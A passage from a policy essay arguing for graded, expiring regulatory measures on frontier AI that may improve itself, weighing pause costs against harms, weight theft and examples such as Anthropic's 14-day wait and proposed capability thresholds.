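People disagree widely about all these numbers. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes a skeptic, Giansiracusa, who does not "really see the cause for concern". Someone who fears a disaster a hundred times as bad would set *L* at 10,000, and the threshold for the permanent measure would fall to 0.2%, so almost any suspicion would justify it. Officials should therefore have to defend their estimate of the harm as carefully as their estimate of its probability. They should also count the disasters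 that the measure might cause, such as leaving a hostile government with the only advanced AI.

With the bad estimates in Holmes's Buck v. Bell opinion, the formula would have favored sterilization. Holmes feared that the country would be "swamped with incompetence", which made the harm seem enormous, and he treated sterilization as a minor sacrifice. The formula also leaves out rights. Many people would say that a state should not sterilize someone without consent even if its estimates are correct, but few would say the same about delaying a product.

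### Graded measures and the danger of being late

The difference between 1% and 17% is a reason to start with mild measures. Officials might require more reports after one worrying result, a short delay after a second, and a release limited to vetted customers if the problem remained. A longer block would need stronger evidence. Each measure would end on a fixed date unless officials justified renewing it, so a company would not have to prove that a measure was a mistake to have it lifted.

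Anthropic is trying one such step voluntarily. Lotz reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to improve later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside the companies and limits on the speed of self-improvement. He calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable". His company would lose a great deal from a halt, but so would its customers. A law that only slowed development would still leave more time to correct errors.

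OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggest limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as confidence in safety methods grows. Companies would have to show stronger safeguards as their models passed each threshold. As 凤凰网 summarizes it, the proposal includes no method of enforcement. A graded rule also needs a sound test at each step, and one possible measure, how well a model predicts text, is hard to compare between companies, as OpenAI's chief scientist admits.

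The most serious objection is that gradual measures may come too late. While officials wait for a second test, a thief could copy the weights, the developer could publish them, or staff could put the model to work inside the company. The decision rule can show how much this matters. Suppose again that a permanent measure costs 20 and prevents all 100 units of harm, while a pause costs 1 but prevents only some of it. The permanent measure costs 19 more, so it is the better choice only if the extra harm it prevents is worth that:

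| Harm the pause prevents | Permanent measure is better if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| 95 | 79% |
| 60 | 32% |
| 20 | 19% |

Starting gently makes sense when a later pause would still prevent most of the harm, as it may for a model that runs only on well-guarded computers. If the weights are easy to steal, officials have much less reason to wait. They could also make a later pause more likely to work by requiring better security from the start, which would protect the public without stopping the company's work.

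Expiry dates could let a dangerous model go on sale because an understaffed agency missed a deadline. They could also become a formality. The Patriot Act of 2001 put an end date on 16 surveillance powers, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

What happens when a deadline passes should depend on whether officials could correct a mistake. If a block on a model that runs only on its developer's computers lapses, they can usually impose it again, though perhaps not before a fast-moving attack. They can't recall weights that are published after a ban lapses, so that ban should stay in place until someone has tested the model. If the agency keeps delaying the test, the developer should be able to ask a judge to order it.
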